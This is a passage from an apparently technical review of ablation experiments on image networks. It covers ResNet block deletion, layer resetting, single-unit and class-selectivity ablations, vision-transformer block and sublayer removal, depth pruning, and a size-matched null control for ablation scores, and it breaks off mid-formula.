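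They concluded that only short paths matter. More than 95 per cent of the paths in the 54-block network go through 19 to 35 blocks. To see which paths affect training, they measured the gradient, which the training procedure uses to change the weights. They sent it back through randomly selected blocks and along the shortcuts around the others, and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. They then multiplied its size at each path length by the number of paths of that length, and estimated that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

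Deletion mainly removes long paths. If d of n blocks are deleted, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. After 10 deletions, this formula gives 34 per cent for paths of 5 blocks, 1.5 per cent for paths of 17 and 0.04 per cent for paths of 27. Short paths do survive better, but most of those that supposedly matter are lost too.

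As a further check, Veit and colleagues trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which kept the paths short. Its error rate was 5.96 per cent, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10 per cent. This is good evidence that training does not need long paths. It is weaker evidence about which parts of the finished network a prediction depends on, because the gradient describes only how the weights changed during training.

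A simpler explanation is that most blocks change the residual stream only a little. Removing one block then leaves the input to later blocks nearly the same, and the order of neighbouring blocks matters little. Small changes can still add up, which would explain why the error rises steadily as more blocks are removed. This explanation fits the deletion and reordering results without treating paths as independent.

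### Newer work on block removal

*Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026) uses the same operation, which it calls block eviction, in a method for compressing networks such as ResNet-50, where the aim is to find blocks that can be removed permanently. The ReLU after each addition in the original ResNet design does not interfere with deleting a block that has an identity shortcut. The block's input has already passed through a ReLU and contains no negative values, so another ReLU leaves it unchanged.

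*Towards an Optimal Control Perspective of ResNet Training* (2025) also removed many blocks at once. It trained a 54-block network with 64 filters throughout, so the number of channels stayed constant between stages, and added a training loss that makes the later blocks' contributions vanish in networks like this one. Accuracy stopped improving after about 12 blocks. Keeping only those 12 gave 91.26 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 91.64 per cent for the whole network and 91.43 per cent for a 12-block network trained in the standard way. Because of the added loss, the result does not imply that 42 blocks of an ordinary ResNet are dispensable.

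For small networks, researchers can now test every combination of removed blocks. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) turns the main branch of each block on or off in two ImageNet networks and keeps all the shortcuts. It runs all 256 combinations of ResNet-18's 8 blocks on 10,000 images, and all 65,536 combinations of ResNet-34's 16 blocks on 1,000 images. Removing one block at a time would cover only 16 of those 65,536 combinations. The images have no labels, so the study measures how often the altered network agrees with the full one, not how accurate it is.

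ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, would allow a cleaner test of the downsampling peaks. According to *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026), the smallest of three common versions has 18 residual blocks in four stages. Separate layers between the stages shrink the grid and double the channels, so every block's shortcut can pass its input through unchanged. If the first block of a stage still mattered most, a projection in its shortcut could not be the reason.

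### Resetting layers to untrained weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, compared the layers of a plain network by replacing a layer's weights with random ones rather than deleting the layer. The altered layer's output still has the right shape and depends on the image, so the network does not automatically fail.

They used two kinds of random weights. Re-initialisation restores the layer's initial random values from before training, while re-randomisation draws new values from the same distribution. They called a layer ambient if resetting it had a negligible effect and critical otherwise. They set no fixed threshold because the results fell into two clearly separate groups.

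In a small fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance. When layers were instead re-initialised to the values they had before training, only the first was critical. This suggests that the trained layers had adapted to the random values their neighbours started with. Re-initialisation therefore tests whether the network needs what a layer learned, but not whether it needs the layer itself.

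VGG networks on CIFAR-10 followed a similar pattern, with critical layers near the input and ambient ones near the output. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network, and each stage behaved somewhat like a small VGG, with its sensitive layers at the start. This agrees with the peaks Veit and colleagues found. Residual blocks that tolerated re-initialisation also tolerated new random weights, possibly because the shortcut contributes much more than the main branch.

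The difficulty of the task also mattered, as many blocks that were ambient on CIFAR-10 became critical on ImageNet, especially in smaller networks such as ResNet-18. The table shows error rates in per cent and covers every block except the first of each stage. "One block reset" is the average over these blocks. For the last two columns, the researchers trained new networks with all of these blocks either frozen at their random starting values or removed.

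| Data and network | Intact | One block reset | All frozen | All left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting one block of the ImageNet ResNet-152 raises the error by only 0.68 points on average, but a network trained without any of these blocks does 9.76 points worse. Zhang, Bengio and Singer conclude that ImageNet networks need at least the random transformations that frozen blocks provide. The ResNet-152 results support this conclusion, but the smaller ResNet-50 did better without the blocks than with frozen ones.

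Layers that were ambient when reset individually were generally not ambient when reset together. In the deeper ResNets, resetting all but the first block of each stage severely hurt performance. Resetting every other block hurt it much less, and about half the layers could be reset at once if they were grouped well.

Most of these networks used neither batch normalisation nor weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small. This made them less accurate than usual. The ImageNet ResNet-50 had an error rate of about 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent with both methods. The pattern of critical and ambient layers was still clear in networks that used these methods.

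*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) used layer resetting to test whether particular layers stored memorised examples. The networks were trained with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, and they could fit those labels only by memorising the mislabelled images. Resetting the final layers to earlier states had little effect on predictions for these images, and the layers that mattered for them were similar to those that mattered for correctly labelled images.

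### Ablating part of a layer

Another way to compare the layers of a plain network is to remove only some of the filters in each. In 2019, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* did this with a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. It took each filter in turn, found the filters in the same layer with the most similar weights, and zeroed the whole group. The groups contained 1, 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the layer's filters. Removing similar filters together makes it less likely that a close duplicate left in the network hides the effect of the removal.

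The layers that the study numbers 33 and 46 were the most sensitive to losing filters. The numbering appears to include normalisation, ReLU and pooling steps, which would make these the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers. They differed most clearly from the other layers when 10 per cent of the filters were missing. At 25 per cent, several earlier layers also became much more sensitive, while layer 40 was hardly affected, possibly because other filters duplicated its features.

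The comparison is less certain because this VGG-19 had batch normalisation. If only the filters' weights and biases were zeroed, each ablated channel would still have had a constant value, and the size of these constants could explain some of the differences between layers.

Although the finished network depended most on these two layers, retraining easily repaired the damage from removing their filters. When either layer lost 25 per cent of its filters, one pass through the training images brought the network within one percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy. (Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five highest logits.) Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80 per cent of the filters in one of these layers, retraining brought accuracy back to within four points of the original.

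Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found a very different pattern in a ResNet-50. They set a random share of the values entering each stage to zero and measured the network's percentage accuracy on ImageNet.

| Where values were zeroed | 25% zeroed | 50% zeroed | 75% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Before stage 2 | 45.09 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
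| Before stage 3 | 69.19 | 28.35 | 0.52 |
| Before stage 4 | 73.95 | 64.12 | 18.95 |
| Before the final averaging | 75.74 | 75.21 | 73.57 |

Zeroing a quarter of the values before the first stage reduced accuracy to chance, although residual networks can lose whole blocks with little harm. Deleting a block removes only its term from the residual stream, whereas zeroing values before a stage damages the stream itself, and the shortcuts carry that damage forward. Zeroing values at the end of the network does little harm, which Naseer and colleagues suggest may be because the network then averages over positions.

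### Class selectivity and single filters

Some filters respond mostly to one class, and it seems natural to assume that these are the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablating single units, meaning either single neurons or whole channels of a convolutional network. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

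selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for beagles and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Selectivity poorly predicted how much the test loss rose when a unit was ablated. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where selective channels were, if anything, less important. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective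 units might be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network could mislead researchers.

They also ablated growing sets of units in random order. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly under ablation than the five that did worst.

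In these experiments, replacing channels with their means did more damage than replacing them with zero, the reverse of the usual result in the transformer studies. This may be because zero is an ordinary value after a ReLU, while the mean may not be. For example, a selective channel that is 0 on nine images and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1, a value it never takes.

### Damage to one class

Ablating a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and by 15 per cent for bedrooms. Ablating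 a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 per cent.

Average accuracy hardly moves because each class is only one of 365 equally common classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about 0.1 of the 0.2 points lost.

Selectivity does help predict this kind of damage. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units do not matter more for overall accuracy, but found that removing them tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class most affected. They also trained a simple model on three copies of AlexNet to predict which class each unit would affect most. When the model used only the units' selectivity for each class, it was right about 38 per cent of the time on two other copies, compared with about 0.3 per cent for picking one of the 365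 classes at random.

The largest accuracy drop among hundreds of classes can be large by chance. Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet test set had only 50 images per class, so one more error lowers a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Their comparison with random directions helps to rule this explanation out. They applied a random rotation to a layer's outputs, which mixes the units together, zeroed one of the resulting coordinates and reversed the rotation. Picking the largest drop is equally prone to chance effects here, but zeroing real units still caused larger drops in single classes.

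Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed sets of units from a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they used training images to rank the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then tested joint removals on new images. The table gives their results for ski resorts. The middle column is accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column is ordinary accuracy over all classes, where guessing would score 0.27 per cent.

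| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing 20 units eliminated nearly all of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results for the other classes were similar. Removing a class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on the two-way test, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 per cent. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a recognisable concept tended to be important to many classes, as one would expect of a snow or tree detector.

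Removing a unit can raise accuracy on some classes, possibly because the unit supported a rival class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that ablating one unit in a small digit network lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Some ablations in the paper's VGG-19 also raised accuracy on particular classes.

Later work questioned how much single-unit ablation can establish about selectivity. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos point out that other units may duplicate the ablated one, so a small effect does not prove that the ablated unit's information is unimportant. Neuron Shapley, a later scoring method, addresses this by averaging a unit's effect over many sets of other ablations. Leavitt and Morcos also note that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not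 whether it needed to learn them, so they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this with evidence that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

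For groups of similar units, the link between response and damage is clearer. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) silenced face-selective units throughout a network. The more strongly these units responded to a category, the worse the network became at recognizing that category, with a correlation of −0.61 between response and change in recognition. Silencing them only in the first five layers also sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces, so part of the damage reached the output through intact units in later layers.

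## Removing blocks, attention and MLP layers from vision transformers

Most papers call each layer of a standard vision transformer a block. Each block has one shortcut around its attention and another around its MLP, so a researcher can remove the whole block, only the attention or only the MLP, and run the rest of the network as usual.

### What each removal bypasses

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, describe the three removals with two switches, m_A for attention and m_M for the MLP. A switch is 1 when its part is on and 0 when it is off. If x stands for the vectors entering the block, then

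a = x + m_A × attention(norm(x))

output = a + m_M × MLP(norm(a))

With the attention off, no information moves between positions in this block, so the class token gets no new information from the patches. The MLP still runs, but its input is x instead of a. With the MLP off, attention still moves information between positions, and the next block receives a. With both off, x passes through unchanged. Later blocks run on the changed output, so all three removals measure the total effect of zero ablation.

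Removing a whole block can do less harm than removing only its attention or its MLP. Suppose the residual stream is a single number, 1, and there is no normalisation. The attention adds 4 to make 5, and the MLP then subtracts four fifths of its input, which returns the stream to 1. Removing the whole block therefore leaves the output unchanged at 1. Removing only the MLP changes the output to 5, and removing only the attention changes it to 0.2, because the MLP still subtracts four fifths of its input.

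### The experiments of 2021

Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed parts of base and large vision transformers pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or about 300 million images. Apart from the first block, they could remove any single block, attention layer or MLP without losing much accuracy. Veit and colleagues had found something similar for ResNets. Removing parts had less effect on larger networks and on those trained on the smallest dataset.

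They then removed several blocks at once, always keeping the first block and drawing 25 random sets of each size. Accuracy fell gradually as they removed more blocks. It fell faster in smaller networks and in networks trained on more images, which may mean that these networks make fuller use of their layers.

Removing attention layers or MLPs did less harm than removing the same number of whole blocks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the two parts of a block have not adapted closely to each other. The evidence is weak, since removing a block takes out twice as many parts. They also found that removing MLPs did less harm than removing attention layers, whereas in language models removing attention layers seemed to do less harm.

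They also blocked attention between patches, allowing it only between the patches and the class token. This made little difference to accuracy in the last few blocks but reduced it significantly in the first few. Late attention layers therefore seem to matter mainly because they bring information to the class token, and removing one cuts off that information.

Naseer and colleagues set a random share of the values entering a block to zero instead of removing the block. They did this in ViT-L, a large vision transformer, and DeiT-B, a base-sized one trained only on ImageNet. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage accuracy among the six blocks they tested, every second block from the first to the eleventh.

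| Network | 25% zeroed | 50% zeroed | 75% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 73.3 to 76.3 | 60.6 to 70.6 | 26.0 to 53.4 |
| DeiT-B | 48.5 to 62.0 | 28.4 to 43.9 | 10.9 to 24.1 |

For the two smaller amounts of damage, the location of the block made a moderate difference to accuracy. With three quarters of the values zeroed, the differences between some blocks were larger. ViT-L kept 53.4 per cent accuracy when the damage came before the seventh block, but only 26.0 per cent when it came before the first. Neither network had a weak point like the start of the ResNet-50, where zeroing a quarter of the values reduced accuracy to chance.

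These figures don't show how much each block contributes because, as in the ResNet test, the zeros damage the stream itself. DeiT-B classifies 81.7 per cent of the images correctly when intact and lost between 19.7 and 33.2 percentage points with a quarter of the values zeroed, yet removing a well-chosen block from a network of the same design can barely lower its accuracy.

### Replacing contributions from the last layer backwards

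Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, wrote each network's final representation as a sum of contributions from its components, then used mean ablation on the layers. They replaced the last layer's contribution with its average over the dataset, then did the same for each earlier layer in turn, keeping the previous replacements in place. They measured ImageNet accuracy at each step.

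The experiment measures only each component's direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to the final representation. This can differ widely from its total effect.

In this order, though, the two effects are nearly the same. In a network with three layers, the final representation is x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃. Replacing the last two contributions with their averages, μ₂ and μ₃, gives x₀ + c₁ + μ₂ + μ₃. Running the later layers again would change nothing, because their outputs are already fixed. Only the normalisation steps, which rescale the sum, could make a difference. The results therefore show how well each network would classify images if each layer after a certain point added the same vector for every image.

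Balasubramanian and colleagues tested six networks. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT (which mixes attention with convolutions) were trained on ImageNet with labels, and DINO was trained on ImageNet without them. The other two, DINOv2 and CLIP, were trained on much larger datasets, and their accuracy fell quickly to zero once the outputs of the last few layers were held constant. The accuracy of the four ImageNet networks declined more gradually and reached zero only after more than half their layers were ablated this way. MaxViT lost very little accuracy when its last four layers were ablated.

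The researchers conclude that networks trained on ImageNet encode useful features redundantly across layers. DINO and DINOv2 both learned without labels, so DINO's result suggests that the training images matter more than whether labels were used. The two also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the images. In an earlier related test on DeiT networks, Naseer and colleagues passed the class token from each block straight to the classification head. Accuracy was highest for the last few blocks.

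Balasubramanian and colleagues also conclude that the first few layers contribute little to the output. This holds at most for direct contributions. Their procedure reaches the first layers only after accuracy has fallen to zero, so it cannot reveal any further damage. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed single blocks and let the change affect the later ones, only the first block was essential.

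### Depth pruning without retraining

Depth pruning permanently removes layers to make a network faster. Viespoli and Nanni studied how much depth pruning vision transformers tolerate without retraining. They tested four networks that already had an ImageNet classification head, using the dataset's 50,000 validation images.

To choose what to remove, they ran 512 images through each intact network and compared the vectors entering a block with those leaving it. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

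similarity = average of (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

Here x is a vector entering the block, y is the vector leaving it at the same position, and the average is over all images and positions. They removed the blocks with the highest similarity first, assuming that a block that hardly changes its input does little. They ranked attention layers and MLPs the same way. The table gives percentage accuracy after removing whole blocks, with a dash where they give no exact figure.

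| Blocks removed | ViT-Base (12 blocks) | DeiT-Base (12 blocks) | DINOv2-Giant (40 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.32 | 81.81 | 86.53 |
| 1 | 73.22 | 81.37 | – |
| 2 | 59.61 | 79.19 | 86.52 |
| 3 | 36.94 | 77.45 | – |
| 4 | 3.25 | 72.16 | 86.46 |
| 5 | – | 67.77 | – |
| 6 | – | 38.52 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 85.67 |
| 12 | – | – | 81.08 |
| 16 | – | – | 65.07 |

Removing one block from ViT-Base lowers its accuracy by 7 points, and removing four leaves it with almost none. DINOv2-Giant keeps 98.4 per cent of its original accuracy after ten blocks are removed. Removing eight makes it 1.24 times as fast and reduces the energy used per image by about 20 per cent.

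ViT-Base's 7-point loss is compatible with the earlier lesion study, though it looks larger than that study would suggest. This ViT-Base is a small network pretrained on a large dataset, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found that both properties are associated with greater sensitivity.

Viespoli and Nanni connect DINOv2's robustness with its depth. Part of the difference between DINOv2-Giant and the base networks comes from comparing them by the number of blocks removed, since one block is a twelfth of a base network but only a fortieth of DINOv2-Giant. DeiT-Base is close to DINOv2 when they are compared by the share of blocks removed. DeiT-Base keeps 94.7 per cent of its accuracy after losing a quarter of its blocks, and DINOv2 keeps 98.4 per cent. After losing about 40 per cent, DeiT-Base keeps 82.8 per cent and DINOv2 keeps 75.2 per cent. ViT-Base is fragile whether removal is measured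 by the number or the share of blocks.

The fourth network, SwinV2-Base, has 24 blocks in four stages and an accuracy of 84.7 per cent when intact. Viespoli and Nanni never removed the layers that shrink the grid between stages. SwinV2 kept 96.2 per cent of its accuracy without eight of its attention layers, but removing whole blocks soon reduced its accuracy. It did best when they ranked attention layers and MLPs in one list. The first eight layers removed were then all attention layers, and later ones included MLPs. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent after 16 removals, without the sudden collapse that came from removing many attention layers alone.

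### Whole blocks and sublayers in DINOv2

Viespoli and Nanni found that DINOv2-Giant lost much less accuracy when they removed ten whole blocks than when they removed only ten attention layers or ten MLPs, even though each block contains both. It kept 98.4 per cent of its accuracy without the blocks, 83.7 per cent without the attention layers and 89.5 per cent without the MLPs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found the opposite in 2021, as had an earlier study of the same method in language models, where removing whole blocks was among the most harmful choices.

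One possible explanation is that the two parts of a block partly cancel each other, as in the example with the numbers 4 and four fifths. But the removed units also came from different depths. According to the published similarity scores, the ten whole blocks are the 3rd to the 11th and the 39th, while the ten attention layers and the ten MLPs all come from the last ten blocks. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a unit's size from the effect of its position in the network.

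The position of the removed layers could easily explain the damage from removing attention. Without attention in the last ten blocks, the class token cannot collect more information from the patches after the 30th block, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the class token changes fastest in the later layers. A fairer test would remove the attention layers, and then the MLPs, from the same ten blocks that DINOv2 can do without.

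The base networks do not share DINOv2's pattern. When ViT-Base's computation was cut by 10.5 per cent, which corresponds to removing two MLPs, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points to 77.98 per cent. Removing a single whole block lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

### The effect of the training recipe

With four blocks removed, DeiT-Base classifies 72.16 per cent of images correctly and ViT-Base 3.25 per cent. The two models have the same architecture, so the gap must come from their weights. ViT-Base was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. DeiT-Base was trained only on ImageNet, with strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and regularisation (measures against overfitting).

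The gap is partly due to which blocks were removed. The similarity ranking selected four neighbouring blocks for removal from ViT-Base, the 7th to the 10th, and the 3rd, 4th, 10th and 12th from DeiT-Base. Removing neighbouring blocks could be worse, because the next block then receives vectors from much earlier in the network than it would if the removed blocks were spread out.

Another method, TOAST, gives a rough check on whether the spacing of the blocks explains the difference between DeiT-Base and ViT-Base. It replaces several neighbouring blocks with a single linear map fitted to a few hundred images. Viespoli and Nanni reran it on the same networks and, in one version, chose the blocks whose replacement gave the highest accuracy on 2,000 training images. With four neighbouring blocks replaced, DeiT-Base reached 58.79 per cent accuracy and ViT-Base 21.80 per cent. DeiT-Base is still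 well ahead, so spacing does not account for the whole difference.

The result agrees with the 2021 finding that networks trained on more images tolerate removals less well. The two networks differ in data, augmentation and regularisation, so the result doesn't show which part of the training recipe is responsible. Stochastic depth, a common form of regularisation in transformers that skips random blocks during training, is an obvious candidate, but testing it would require networks that differ only in their use of it.

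### Training a new classification head

ViT-Base collapsed without four of its blocks, but its final representation was evidently still useful for telling images apart. Viespoli and Nanni also froze the pruned networks and trained a new linear classification head on each of 12 other datasets, which range from plankton and tree bark to medical images. ViT-Base averaged 79.3 per cent with all its blocks and 77.3 per cent without the four, so the collapse does not mean that the missing blocks held nearly all its information about the image.

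These datasets have between 3 and 44 classes, so classifying their images may require less information than distinguishing ImageNet's thousand classes. Even so, the small loss suggests that much of the drop on ImageNet came from a mismatch between the altered representation and a head fitted to the original one. The component counterfactual includes this mismatch in the effect. That is right for describing the trained network, but it makes a large drop poor evidence that the removed blocks held information found nowhere else.

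DINOv3, which was included only in these tests because it had no ImageNet head, was much more fragile. Its average fell from 84.9 to 77.2 per cent without four of its 24 blocks, and to 57.1 per cent without eight. Its makers had trained it to imitate a far larger network. Viespoli and Nanni suggest that this left it little spare capacity, but they call this a hypothesis because they tested only one such network.

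Some removals raised the average score. DINOv2-Giant's rose from 82.0 to 87.5 per cent without eight of its MLPs, but most of that gain came from the two smallest datasets. On one of them, the intact network's head had been trained so briefly that it predicted the same class for every image, which made the intact score artificially low. The median gain across datasets was only about 1.2 points.

### Input-output similarity and measured damage

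Computing the similarity between a block's input and output takes one pass through the intact network, while measuring damage takes another pass for every removal. If similarity predicted damage well, it could replace ablation scores and require less computation. But it only measures how much a block changes the direction of the vectors passing through it, and later layers may amplify a small change or be little affected by a large one.

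Cosine similarity also does not measure changes in length. A block that doubled every vector would have a similarity of 1, but removing it would double the relative weight of everything later blocks add. The average also weights all positions equally. In ViT-Base, the class token is the only position the classification head uses, but it is one of 197 positions, so it makes up only about half a per cent of the score.

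In several cases, similarity did not predict the damage from removal. The first blocks removed from ViT-Base and DeiT-Base had close similarity scores, 0.884 and 0.897, but the losses were 7.10 and 0.44 points respectively. In DINOv2-Giant, the ten most similar attention layers all scored higher than any MLP, yet removing them did more harm than removing the ten most similar MLPs. In DINOv3, the four most similar attention layers scored between 0.996 and 0.998, but removing them lowered the average over the 12 datasets from 84.9 to 67.6 per cent, even with a new head.

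Some of the published scores for blocks and their sublayers cannot describe the same vectors. In DINOv3's last block, the attention layer has a similarity of 0.997 and the MLP 0.999, which correspond to turns of about 4 and 3 degrees. Together they could turn a vector by at most about 7 degrees, but the whole block's similarity is 0.135, which corresponds to 82 degrees. A few early DINOv2 blocks have a similar but smaller mismatch. Viespoli and Nanni may have measured blocks and sublayers at different points in these networks, so comparing block scores with sublayer scores is risky.

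The ranking also depends on the images. The 512 images came from a reduced version of ImageNet, 64 pixels across, which the researchers enlarged to fit each network. When they ranked the blocks again using 500 ordinary ImageNet images, removing the top-ranked block lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by 4.3 points instead of 7.1, so the original ranking had not picked the least harmful block to remove. But the ordinary images did not always give a better ranking. With five blocks removed, DeiT-Base's accuracy fell to 54.37 per cent under the new ranking and 67.77 per cent under the old one.

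Similarity partly predicts how much damage removing a block will do. Viespoli and Nanni compared removing blocks chosen by similarity with removing random ones on five datasets, using three random draws and new heads each time. Removing four blocks from ViT-Base led to a loss of 4.2 points when they were chosen by similarity and 13.3 points when they were chosen at random. For eight blocks of SwinV2, the losses were 4.9 and 10.6 points. In DINOv2, the advantage over random choice was not statistically significant. Every block there has a similarity of at least 0.93, so there is little difference to rank them by.

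These comparisons show that similarity can help avoid the worst choices in some networks, but not that it orders the blocks correctly. Checking the order would require scoring the network with each block removed on its own, and Viespoli and Nanni do not report these scores for every block. Computing them for ViT-Base would take only 13 passes through the test images.

Their experiments with TOAST directly compare measured accuracy with a different proxy, the error of a linear map in imitating a series of consecutive blocks. One version chose the blocks with the smallest error, and the other chose by accuracy on the 2,000 training images. With 16 blocks of DINOv2-Giant replaced, the first version classified 13.56 per cent of the test images correctly and the second 74.38 per cent.

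## Testing whether the damage comes from what a component computes

Accuracy can fall after an ablation for two reasons. The network may have lost something the component computed, or the ablation may have disturbed the residual stream at a sensitive place, where any change of that size would have done as much harm. A single-removal score does not distinguish between them. In a preprint of November 2026, Kousar and Zia propose a control called a size-matched null, which is a second perturbation of the same size at the same place, scrambled so that it no longer matches what the component computed. If the null does as much damage as the real ablation, the score mostly reflects how sensitive that place is.

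### Building the null

Let x be a component's output at one position of one image, with one number per channel, and let x̄ be its average over a set of reference images. Mean ablation replaces x with x̄, which amounts to adding

Δ = x̄ − x

to the output. The null also adds Δ to x, but scrambles it first. In a shuffled null, the numbers in Δ move to different channels in a random order. In a sign-flip null, each number stays in its channel, and a random selection of them change sign. The table shows an invented output with four channels, where x is (3, 1, 0, 4) and x̄ is (1, 2, 0, 2).

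| Perturbation | Added to x | Resulting output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | −2, 1, 0, −2 | 1, 2, 0, 2 |
| Shuffled null | 1, −2, −2, 0 | 4, −1, −2, 4 |
| Sign-flip null | 2, 1, 0, −2 | 5, 2, 0, 2 |

All three additions have the same length, √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3. The content effect compares the damage:

C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation

If accuracy is 82.0 per cent under the null and 81.7 per cent under the real ablation, C is 0.3 percentage points. A positive C means that the real ablation lowered accuracy more than the null did.

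The real ablation removes everything specific to the image from the component's output, while the null keeps that output and adds an equally large disturbance. C compares the harm done by the two. A value near zero means that removing the image-specific signal did no more harm on average than disturbing it. The signal may still have been useful, and the two perturbations may harm predictions on different images.

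Shuffling only makes sense for components with many channels. A single filter produces one channel, so shuffling would move the perturbation to another filter's channel, and only the sign flip would keep it in place.

### The networks in the study

*MambaVision* (Hatamizadeh and Kautz, 2024) describes a classifier with four stages. The first two are convolutional. In the last two, the earlier blocks use Mamba, which reads the grid positions one after another and keeps a running summary, and the later blocks use attention. Kousar and Zia tested three sizes, T, S and B, with about 32, 50 and 98 million weights. They ablated the Mamba or attention module of each block in the last two stages, which gives 12 modules each in T and S and 15 in B. Their labels count from zero, so L2B4 is the fifth block of the third stage.

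A null that always matched the real ablation would be useless as a test, so they also ran it on two networks without Mamba. DeiT-Small is a standard vision transformer with 12 layers and the same grid throughout. Swin-T has 12 attention blocks and shrinks its grid in stages, as MambaVision does. They tested all five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten shuffles for each block.

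### Results for single blocks

In the table, damage is the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from ablating one block. The fourth and fifth columns give the number of blocks where C differed significantly from zero after a correction for testing many blocks at once.

| Network | Damage | Largest C, ignoring sign | Real ablation worse | Null worse | Content share R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
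| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 6 | 2 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the null reproduced nearly all of the damage. Averaged over the model's 12 blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Kousar and Zia had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.10 points either way as negligible, so real and null damage count as equivalent here. The blocks also ranked in nearly the same order under the nulls as under the real ablations, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The one clear exception was L3B3, the last attention block, where the real ablation did 0.23 points of damage and the null did 0.04.

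Results from the two other networks show that the test can detect damage that comes from what a component computes. Ablating the attention in DeiT-Small's second layer caused a drop of 9.7 points, compared with 5.4 under the null. For one early Swin-T block, the drop was 1.9 points under the real ablation and 0.9 under the null.

The average of C over all blocks is a poor summary on its own. In Swin-T it was only 0.07 points, close to MambaVision's values, because positive and negative values of C partly cancelled out.

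### Content share

MambaVision's small content effects are less surprising when one considers how little damage its blocks do. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a positive content effect of one point. Kousar and Zia therefore scale the content effects by the damage. If d is the loss from ablating a block, the content share is

R = √(average of C² − noise) / √(average of d²)

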